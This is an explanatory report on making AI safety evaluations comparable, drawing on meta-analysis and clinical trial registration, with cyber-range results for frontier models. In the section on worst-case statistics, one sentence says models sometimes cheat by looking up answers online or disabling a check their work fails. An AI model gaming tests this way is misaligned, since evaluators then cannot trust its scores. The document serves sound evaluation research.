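# Standardizing AI safety evaluations so that results from different evaluators can be combined

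## What does it take for results from different evaluators to add up?

An AI safety evaluation tests, under stated conditions, what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs, and governments use them to judge what risks a new model brings. Several organisations often test the same model, and their combined results could be more informative than any one result alone. To be combined, the results must be comparable, and the published ones must fairly represent everything the evaluators found. Standardization means agreement on how evaluators plan, run and report their tests. Medical researchers faced the same problem with clinical trials, which compare treatments in groups of patients, and developed a statistical theory of how to combine separate studies.

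### One evaluation, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes *Inspect*, free software for building and running evaluations. The *Inspect* guide includes a small worked example, a "Capture the Flag" exercise in which the model has to find a string of text (the flag) hidden somewhere on a computer system.

The evaluator names the model to test, ideally with its exact version. A dataset supplies the tasks, each with a description and the files that the software copies into an isolated environment. A prompt tells the model that it is a player looking for a flag in a certain format. The model gets two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. It has up to three attempts to submit the flag, and the software stops it after thirty messages. A scorer checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer, and the score is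 the share of tasks solved.

The protocol consists of all these choices, including the later analysis. The harness is the software that feeds tasks to the model and records and scores its answers. An evaluator can run the same protocol on another company's model by changing one name in the command.

A model's score depends heavily on the protocol used to test it. With one attempt instead of three, or ten messages instead of thirty, the same model would probably solve fewer of the same tasks. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance a model is capable of.

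A score also depends partly on chance. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator treats those tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. The standard error of the 60% score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then about 4.9 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100).

### Who the evaluators are

At least three organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI. OpenAI published a safety overview with results from a new set of tests that check whether the model stays within its authorised scope. A developer that tests its own model is a first-party evaluator, and an evaluator independent of the developer is a third party.

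The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the third parties. The abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the designers deliberately built without a route for an attacker. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe the product the public uses.

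The private security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, used other tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Both outside evaluators found a large jump between the two models, and their agreement is some evidence that the jump is real. But their results, 11 break-ins out of 11 and 38% of 226 challenges, can't be combined into a single, better estimate because they measure different things.

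More evaluators will enter the field. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) includes nine countries and the European Union, and its *Best Practice* (2026) gives guidance to third parties, including those new to evaluation.

### How medicine combines studies

Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from several studies of one question. The standard account is that of Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. Each study contributes an estimate of the effect, Y, and its standard error, SE. The pooled estimate is a weighted average in which each study has the weight 1/SE²:

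pooled estimate = Σ(Y × 1/SE²) / Σ(1/SE²)

pooled standard error = 1 / √Σ(1/SE²)

A study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. Weighting studies this way minimizes the uncertainty of the pooled estimate.

Suppose three trials of a treatment each find a benefit of 10 points on some scale, with a standard error of 6. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about −2 to 22 in each trial. It includes zero, so no trial on its own can rule out that the treatment does nothing. When the trials are pooled, each gets a weight of 1/6², or 1/36. The weights add up to 1/12, so the pooled standard error is √12, or about 3.5. The estimate is still 10, but the interval now runs from about 3 to 17, which excludes zero. Someone who only counted significant results would have found none in the three trials and concluded that the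 treatment doesn't work.

The method needs only an estimate and its standard error from each study, or the figures to compute them, but a headline percentage alone is not enough. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that experimenters report means, standard deviations and the number of participants in every group.

The interval in this example assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect. Trials often estimate different effects because their patients, doses or measurements differ. When results differ by more than chance would produce, statisticians call this heterogeneity. Suppose the three trials had found −2, 10 and 22 points, each again with a standard error of 6. The formula above still gives 10 with a standard error of 3.5. But by the usual measure, I², about 75% of the variation between these results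 is heterogeneity rather than chance.

A random-effects model drops the assumption of a single effect. It treats the true effects as spread around an average and estimates the variance of that spread, τ² (tau squared). As training material from Cochrane (2022) sets out, the weight of each study becomes:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

In the example, the simplest common method estimates τ² at 108. Each trial then has a weight of 1/144, the pooled standard error rises to 6.9, and the interval widens to between −4 and 24, so the benefit is no longer clear. Even this result is unreliable, because three studies give a poor estimate of τ². Deeks and colleagues also stress that the model does not explain why studies disagree. They include "do not do a meta-analysis" among the reasonable options when results point in opposite directions.

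### Three failures that block accumulation

Evidence fails to accumulate when results are never published, when researchers change the measure after seeing the data, or when the measures can't be compared. Each of these problems causes different harm and needs a different remedy.

Missing results are the most dangerous problem for meta-analysis, because the calculation can only use the results that are available. Suppose ten trials test a treatment that has no effect, each with a standard error of 6. By chance, their results are −10, −7, −4, −2, −1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 points, which correctly average to zero. If only the three most favourable trials are published, those with 4, 7 and 10 points, their pooled estimate is 7, with a standard error of 3.5 and a confidence interval from just above 0 to 14. The treatment now appears to have a statistically significant benefit, although nobody falsified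 a number and none of the three trials was significant by itself. A check for heterogeneity would not reveal the problem, because the three published results are fairly consistent with one another.

More research does not fix this. If researchers ran forty such trials and published only the positive half, the published average would settle near 5 points while the pooled standard error fell to 1.3, so the false result would look more certain than before. Cochrane (2021) warns that selective publication may lead to underestimates as well as overestimates. In AI the direction is hard to guess, because a developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities and a high one on a test of good behaviour, while a firm that sells security testing may gain from alarming findings.

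Selective reporting also happens within published studies. If a researcher measures five unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look "significant". Presenting that outcome as the main one, without mentioning that the plan named another, is called outcome switching. AI evaluators have many opportunities to do the same. If a model solves a given task on 10% of attempts, its average success rate over ten attempts is 10%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once is 65%. Both measures are legitimate and can be computed from the same logs, so readers need to know which one the evaluator had chosen before seeing the results. Evaluators can show this through preregistration, which means lodging a dated protocol and analysis plan beforehand. NAAIMES counts preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations.

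Finally, evaluators may publish everything, stick to their plans, and still produce numbers that nobody can combine. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta. Its published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8. The test has some 14,000 questions, so chance explains a difference of only about a point. The rest must come from how people ran or scored the test, and without a record of those details, readers cannot tell which score to compare with another model's. Such records are still uncommon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

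A public registry of studies would help address missing results, and a dated protocol would help address switched outcomes. To make their measures comparable, evaluators would need to agree on how to record what they did, and perhaps use common tests. An evaluator could do any one of these things without doing the others.

### How an evaluation differs from a trial

The remedies from medicine need to be adapted for AI evaluations. A clinical trial takes months or years and needs patients, so it is expensive to repeat and hard to hide. An AI evaluation may take five months to build, as Zero Energy did, but running it again costs little. Constantin gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for a successful break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller tasks can cost much less. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a difficult AISI challenge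 that a model solved for $1.73.

Most AI safety evaluations are cheap to rerun, so an evaluator can reduce random error by adding attempts. Extra attempts do not remove differences caused by using different protocols. Cheap reruns also weaken preregistration, because an evaluator can secretly run a whole test and see the score before registering the plan. A drug company could not do this with a trial of two thousand patients. The exception is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. It needs human participants and resembles a drug trial in cost and design.

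AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug molecule stays the same for decades, so trials from 1995 and 2025 can inform the same estimate. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two newer models had beaten its hardest cyber range, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A meta-analysis that took a year to assemble would mostly describe superseded models.

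Even a single model name may cover several versions. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two checkpoints, or saved states, of Mythos Preview. The newer one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10. The increase could be real, but two sets of ten runs from one unchanged model would differ by three or more successes roughly one time in four. To settle the matter with further runs, an analyst has to know which checkpoint produced which result.

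Models also differ from the patients in a trial, who represent a larger population. A handful of companies make the leading models, often building one on another, and evaluators choose which to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that in its first year the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. An average over models chosen this way cannot be generalized to AI models as a whole. Evaluators can more plausibly treat the tasks as a sample. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so two models may differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Two evaluators' standard errors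 may therefore measure uncertainty about different quantities.

The biggest difference from medicine is that the average may not be the right quantity to estimate. A doctor wants to know what a treatment does for patients on average, but someone worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most that a model can do in capable hands. Suppose one evaluator, with a basic set of tools, finds that a model solves 20% of a set of tasks, and another, after weeks of elicitation, finds that it solves 80%. If their standard errors are equal, the pooled estimate is 50%, which doesn't describe the model's performance under either setup. The 80% is more informative because it shows what the model can do under at least one set of conditions, while the 20% mostly reflects the first evaluator's tools. NAAIMES accordingly suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics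 to assess risk.

Taking the highest recorded score isn't safe either, because the best of many runs partly reflects luck, and models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or disabling a check that their work fails. A low score is no easier to interpret. In *Early lessons*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could achieve. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show only what the model did with the tools and time AISI gave it, so a more determined attacker might have got more out of it.

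## What does clinical trial registration require, and how well is it obeyed?

A clinical trial registry is a public list in which researchers enter each trial before they know how it will turn out, so anyone can see that the trial took place even if its results never appear. Doctors and statisticians spent decades asking for such a list before journals and governments made registration compulsory. Sponsors (the companies, universities and hospitals legally responsible for trials) now register most trials but post results much less reliably.

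### How registration became compulsory

*Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the idea of a registry for all of medicine to a letter published in 1977 by Thomas Chalmers, an American doctor. In 1986 John Simes pooled trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer twice, once using only published trials and once using trials listed in a registry, and the two meta-analyses gave different answers. The registered trials were the fairer sample because nobody had picked them for their results. Simes called for an international registry of all clinical trials.

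Kay Dickersin and Y. Min added a second argument in 1993. They found that researchers, not journal editors, were responsible for every case of non-publication they examined. Editors can't publish articles that researchers don't submit, so a remedy had to apply to researchers at the start of a trial.

Public pressure came in June 2004, when Eliot Spitzer, the attorney general of New York, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. He accused it of withholding negative information about giving the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) to children. The trial at the centre of the case, Study 329, ran from 1994 to 1998. An internal memo from 1998 warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. The 2001 article on the trial called paroxetine effective and well tolerated in adolescents, although one of its tables contained data on suicidal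 risk. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled the case for US$2.5 million.

Three months after the lawsuit, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research* (Eysenbach, 2004), trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register by the start of enrolment, and trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The rule covered any study that assigned people to treatment or comparison groups to learn how a medical intervention affects health.

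Companies and researchers resisted registration at first because they feared extra work and a loss of competition (Bhatt, 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*). But researchers needed journal articles for their careers, and companies needed them to persuade doctors. AI developers, by contrast, mostly publish safety evaluations on their own websites, where no editor can reject them.

The United States already had a narrower law requiring registration of drug trials for serious or life-threatening diseases, but many companies ignored it. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* gives figures for May to July 2004 from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, had registered 95% of the trials it was required to, while the drug industry had registered 66%.

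ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, grew by 73% when the journals' rule took effect, from 13,153 trials before the rule to 22,714 a month after, according to *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals* (Wayant, Scheckel and colleagues, 2017). Less than two years later, the registry held more than 40,000. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, the registry's director, Deborah Zarin, says the "avalanche" began only with the editors' announcement, although experts had long wanted registries.

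Part of the jump was a backlog, because the September deadline brought in trials that had started years earlier. The registry had also just widened its scope. Until October 2004, it accepted only trials under certain FDA permits or with particular funders, according to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which operates it. But the higher rate lasted. Viergever (2015) counted 3,294 new registrations worldwide in 2004 and 23,384 in 2013. The number of published trial articles also grew, but registrations per article still increased fivefold.

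### From registering trials to posting results

The journals' rule made the existence of trials public, but sponsors could still keep their findings private. Laws requiring sponsors to report results came later. In the United States, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 gave sponsors of certain trials one year to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the act covered, until a regulation called the Final Rule clarified this in 2017. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. The rule also allowed the FDA to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

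The European Union introduced its requirements more gradually. DeVito (2022) describes a directive in 2001, a database for regulators in 2004, and a public register in 2011. A European Commission guideline of 2012 told sponsors to post results within 12 months, and by December 2016 it applied to all trials on the register. A new regulation took effect in 2022, with a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Sponsors must now submit a scientific summary and a summary for laypeople within 12 months of the end of the trial, or within six months if children took part. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) withholds the results of some trials in adults, which it classes as "Category 1", until 30 months after the trial ends.

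In the United Kingdom, registering clinical trials and reporting their results became legal duties only on 28 April 2026. Sponsors must register a trial before the first participant consents or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first, and publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end (Collett, *Clinical trials regulations*, 2026). Failure to do either is now an offence (Citeline, *Countdown to Compliance*, 2026).

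### One registration, step by step

Suppose a university plans to test a new depression drug on 200 adults. The trial's primary outcome, the main measure for judging the drug, is each patient's score on a depression scale after 12 weeks.

Before enrolling anyone, the university fills in a minimum data set of 20 fields, including the treatment, the funders, the planned number of patients, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The editors' committee adopted this list from the World Health Organization (WHO), according to *The ICMJE and URM*, an account of the committee. The university must enter the information in a registry the editors accept, rather than just on its own website. *Heterogeneity of primary outcome measures used in clinical trials of treatments* lists the editors' conditions: a non-profit organisation must manage the registry, anyone must be able to register a trial and read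 the entries free of charge, the entries must be searchable, and there must be some check that they are valid.

The registry gives each trial an identifier, which on ClinicalTrials.gov is the letters NCT followed by eight digits. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that authors print this number in their article, with the name of the registry and the date of registration. Readers can then find the trial's registry entry from the article. Reviewers can also search the registry for trials that never led to an article.

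The date shows whether the university registered in time. If it registers after the patients complete their 12 weeks, the entry is not reliable evidence of the original plan, because the researchers may already have seen the data.

The university can still change its entry, and may have a good reason, such as slow recruitment. But the WHO's standards require approved registries to time-stamp every change. If the university replaces "12 weeks" with "6 weeks", readers can see when and ask why.

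Such a change can matter a great deal. Eysenbach describes a 12-month trial of the painkiller celecoxib whose investigators reported only the six-month outcomes, which were more favourable. Critics said most of the ulcer complications came in the second six months. The investigators denied any wrongdoing. If a public registry entry had given the trial's planned length, readers could have spotted the difference without access to company files.

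Finally, the US law requires the university to report results within a year of the primary completion date, which is when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last patient. The university enters its results in tables, and the National Library of Medicine reviews their quality. In the EU, sponsors upload a document instead of filling in tables, which has made poor reporting easier.

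### How many sponsors comply

Most sponsors now register their trials. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics in the UK, asked about all 1,346 clinical trials that received ethical approval in 2024 and found that sponsors had registered or were registering 94% of them (*New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published*, 2026).

Registering on time is less common. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017, of which researchers had registered only 64% in advance. Wayant and colleagues found almost the same share among 128 trials in blood cancer journals. Of these, 83 registered before enrolment, 26 registered during it, and 19 had not registered by the time they ended. The journals published these trials years after the editors had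 promised to reject any that registered late.

Compliance with the laws that require reporting results is worse. The most thorough study of the US rule is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020). They downloaded the whole registry and wrote software that applied the legal definitions to every entry. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of these and on time or late for 64%, which left 1,523 with none. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

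After adjustment for other differences between trials, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and government, such as universities. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Experience mattered even more for reporting on time, with odds about twelve times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. The US government had the worst record, reporting only 31% of its own trials on time.

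The newest official US figure comes from the FDA (2026), which estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. That would mean sponsors had reported results for about 70%, up from 64% in 2019. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined, so the difference may not be a real improvement.

Europe has seen a similar pattern under both its old and new systems. In January 2018 sponsors had reported results for only 49.5% of the 7,274 trials due on the old EU register, according to Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting*. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a 2026 study he led of the first 234 trials to fall due on the new system, which was supposed to be stricter. Sponsors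 had reported results for 116 trials on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. Later figures could be quite different, because the sample is a small part of a registry of more than 8,400 trials and can only include those short enough to start and finish within the system's first few years.

In the UK, where reporting was still voluntary, the Health Research Authority (HRA) asked sponsors about trials that ended in 2023. Sponsors said they had published results on a public registry for 32% of these trials and had not done so for 44%. They never sent the HRA a final report for the remaining 24%.

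Results missing from a trial's registry may still have been published elsewhere. In the California study, researchers had posted results on a registry for 46% of trials but had published articles about 69%, and within five years results were available in some form for 81%. Low compliance rates therefore overstate how much evidence is missing altogether. But the registry is often the only place where results appear, and DeVito and colleagues cite earlier studies in which registry entries were in many respects more complete than journal articles. Someone doing a meta-analysis may also have to wait years for an article.

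### Why obedience varied

Sponsors had little reason to fear enforcement. The FDA first sends a "pre-notice", then a formal notice of noncompliance, and can impose a fine if the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In a July 2026 copy of the enforcement list on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, the column for fines is empty. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

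The FDA chose this approach, and in 2018 one of its officials told the researchers that its goal was voluntary compliance without legal action. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines later petitioned for tougher measures. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to make its pre-notices public but refused to commit to fines. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, again asking for voluntary compliance. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency went further with Duchesnay and Addex, sending both companies noncompliance letters in October.

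In Europe, national regulators hold the power to fine. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a survey in which seven countries had a legal framework for enforcing the reporting deadline, but three of them had not yet set a penalty. Most of the others had maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000, which are small sums for a large drug company, though Belgium could charge up to €250,000. Every EU country has since gained powers to punish missing results on the new registry, but in 2026 Bruckner was still asking when a national agency would first use them. Responsibility for monitoring is also divided, which doesn't help. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) describes it as a duty that the agency shares with the European Commission and the member states.

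Regulators also failed to check what sponsors uploaded, so a count of uploaded files would overstate compliance. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents that left out the number of participants, some of the primary outcomes, or both. In some cases the researchers could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner said sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format". Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that some sponsors blacked out the data or wrote that they were still analysing it.

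Journals had a much stronger threat than regulators, but many of them also failed to check registration. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed trial authors and peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess articles for journals. Of 676 respondents who had recently reviewed a trial, only 232 (34%) had looked at its registry entry. The most common reasons for not looking were that the manuscript gave no registration number (34%), the reviewer had no time (33%), and the entry seemed useless (26%).

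It was unclear who was responsible for checking that a trial was registered. Almost half of the respondents thought the managing editor should do it, about a quarter chose the academic editor, and 7% chose the peer reviewer. Thirteen had not checked because they assumed the journal already had. Of the reviewers who did check, 89% said they mentioned discrepancies in their comments, and 20% advised against acceptance. The true rate of checking was probably below 34%, because only 38% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who care about registration were more likely to reply. A direct link to the registry entry was the easiest remedy and the most popular. Among respondents who wanted peer reviewers to do the checking, 63% thought it would be effective.

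Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, imagines an editor who does check and finds that a sound trial is unregistered. The rule requires the editor to reject it, but rejection would hide its results, and the rule is meant to get every trial reported. If editors make exceptions, however, researchers learn that they can ignore the rule. The editors' committee adopted a strict policy, but the many late registrations among published trials suggest that journals were more lenient in practice.

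Many more trials were exempt from the US results rule, which leaves out phase 1 trials (the earliest tests in people) and small feasibility studies of devices. Sponsors of unapproved products can also apply for a delay. Of the 316,342 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in September 2019, the rule applied to about 21,500, or 7%. In October 2020, 30 leading UK universities had 1,468 completed trials on the site without results, and according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, the US law clearly covered only four of these trials. The true number was probably higher, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also applies to trials from 2007 to 2017. No other law required the universities to post results there.

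Vague entries let sponsors comply without committing to anything. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, examined 2,670 trials that companies registered as the journals' rule came in. In 24% of them the primary outcome field was blank, and the other entries varied widely in how specific they were. Some sponsors instead listed many primary outcomes, which lets them emphasise whichever looks best. Mathieu and colleagues cite a later analysis of 2,178 trials with posted results, in which 20% had more than two primary outcomes and 5% had more than five.

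Some universities lacked the staff to keep up with registration and reporting. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a 2025 survey of US academic centres, found that only about half had an electronic system to track their obligations. Centres that belonged to a federal network for clinical research typically had 0.6 of a full-time post for this work, and the others had 0.23. Large drug companies can employ a whole department, which may explain much of why they meet deadlines more often.

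### What raised compliance

In *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), Goldacre argued for auditing every sponsor in public. He and his colleagues at Oxford then built websites that do this automatically. The EU Trials Tracker appeared in 2018, and a US version followed the Final Rule. The US site, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists the sponsor of every overdue trial, the number of days it is late, and the fines the government could have charged. Its operators were still updating it in November 2026. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a similar site that German researchers built to rate university hospitals on seven practices.

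Publicity alone achieved little in the United States, where the share of results reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019, although the tracker was already running in 2018. In Europe, regulators acted on the same kind of information. Soon after the EU tracker appeared, Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* (2018) reported that the agency planned to pursue late sponsors. The agency drew up lists of overdue trials, and national regulators in at least six countries contacted the sponsors listed. Both RAPS and CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* relay the campaigners' conclusion that direct contact improved reporting. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

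Britain offers better evidence, because its universities and hospitals worked under the same EU rule as their neighbours but faced extra pressure at home. In 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to them about missing results, and they knew they might have to explain themselves to members of Parliament. By May 2021, five years before reporting became a legal duty in Britain, the leading British universities and hospitals had reported results for 94% of their due trials on the EU register. The figure was 69% in Belgium, 58% in Germany, and 55% for leading non-commercial sponsors across Europe.

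The gain did not spread to all British research. The HRA's figure of 32% covers all types of clinical trial and sponsors of every size, while the parliamentary campaign focused on large institutions and the EU register covers only medicines. The HRA's figure also counts only results published within 12 months, while the EU figure includes late results. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that sponsors improved mainly where their reporting was being monitored.

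Funders can also put pressure on researchers, who need their next grant. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* explains that US agencies can withhold grant money from researchers who don't report. It is unclear how well this works. The National Institutes of Health had a good record on registration in 2004, but the government's poor record on its own trials suggests that public funding does not guarantee that results are reported.

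Follow-up by an official body has worked even when the body did little more than ask. The HRA raised the share of sponsors who submit a final report from 68% to 76% by following up with them, and it plans to name those who have not published. The FDA's few formal notices also seem to prompt responses. Its list shows a response letter for six of the first eight, dated three to ten months after the notice.

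European regulators are now trying the same methods on the new registry. In June 2026 the campaign group Health Action International (2026) wrote to the EMA's board about the missing results, joined by 19 other organisations, including TranspariMED, which Bruckner founded. The regulators replied within three weeks, promising email reminders to sponsors, monitoring for each member state and, by the end of 2026, quarterly figures on how many trials have a summary of results. They did not mention fines. They also did not promise that anyone would routinely read the documents, so the new figures could still include files with no results.

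## Did registration expose selective reporting, and did it reduce it?

Outsiders could use a trial registry to discover that researchers had left a trial unpublished or changed its main measure, and researchers who expected this scrutiny might report their trials more honestly. There is strong evidence that registries expose selective reporting, but much weaker evidence that they reduce it. Their effect is hard to isolate because researchers who register their trials differ from those who don't, and registration became common while much else in medicine was changing.

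### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Researchers need a complete list of trials to find out which results are missing from the journals. The FDA had such lists long before the public did. A drug company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, and the protocol must fix the outcomes and the analysis in advance. The company later submits its results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The FDA's records are separate from ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened to the public in 2000.

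Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the published evidence on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the files that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then looked for a journal article on each trial and, when they couldn't find one, asked the company.

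The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged each trial by its planned primary outcome. Turner and colleagues used "questionable" for trials that fell between positive and negative, such as those with no significant benefit on the primary outcome but several on secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, contrary to the FDA | No article found | Total |
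|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA each highlighted some other, favourable result as if it had been the primary outcome. Nine left out the planned primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence. A doctor who read everything in the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%), when the true figure was 38 out of 74 (51%).

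The published articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. Pooling all the trials in the FDA's files gave an effect size of 0.31, while pooling the journal articles gave 0.41, about a third more. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by between 11% and 69%. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give 0.37, so missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the gap, and the way authors wrote up the published trials accounts for the other 0.04.

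The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so they weren't just small, weak studies. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them.

A public registry of protocols alone would have been enough to reveal that 23 trials were missing and that 11 articles had changed the main outcome, but not how much including the missing results would lower the drugs' apparent benefit. To measure that, the researchers also needed the results, which the companies had to give the FDA before they could sell the drugs.

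Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, six remained unpublished and seven (47%) appeared with their true result, compared with 11% of such trials in the older group (four of 37, by the 2022 paper's count).

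The last two trials appeared only in a single article, which pooled them. Its analysis used a method other than the planned one to account for patients who had dropped out, which produced a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the same two trials, the effect size was 0.10 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the benefit was not significant.

For the newer drugs as a group, the journals inflated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as before. The inflation disappeared when the researchers included only doses the FDA had clearly approved.

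The 2022 paper's list of trials also allows a rough test of public registration. It gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. The six unpublished trials were all among the eight without a number. Of the trials that weren't positive, six of the eight with a registry number were published with their true result, compared with one of the seven without. The difference is large, but it may reflect one company's decisions, because five of the seven trials without a number tested the same drug, vilazodone.

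Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the new registration rules played a major role in the improvement. But they accept that it might have happened anyway, because antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity.

### Changed outcomes in published trials

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that compared articles with their registry entries. In the median study, 31% of trials had a different primary outcome in the article than in the registry. Most often, the article included a primary outcome that the researchers had never registered. Other articles dropped the registered primary outcome, demoted it to a secondary outcome or changed when it was measured.

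The results varied widely between studies, partly because the studies used different versions of the registry entries. Eighteen used the version that was current at the time of the study, and their median rate of discrepancies was 26%. Six used the outcome registered before the trial began, and their median was 41%. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit a registry entry afterwards to match their article. If so, a reader who doesn't look at the earlier versions will miss many of the changes.

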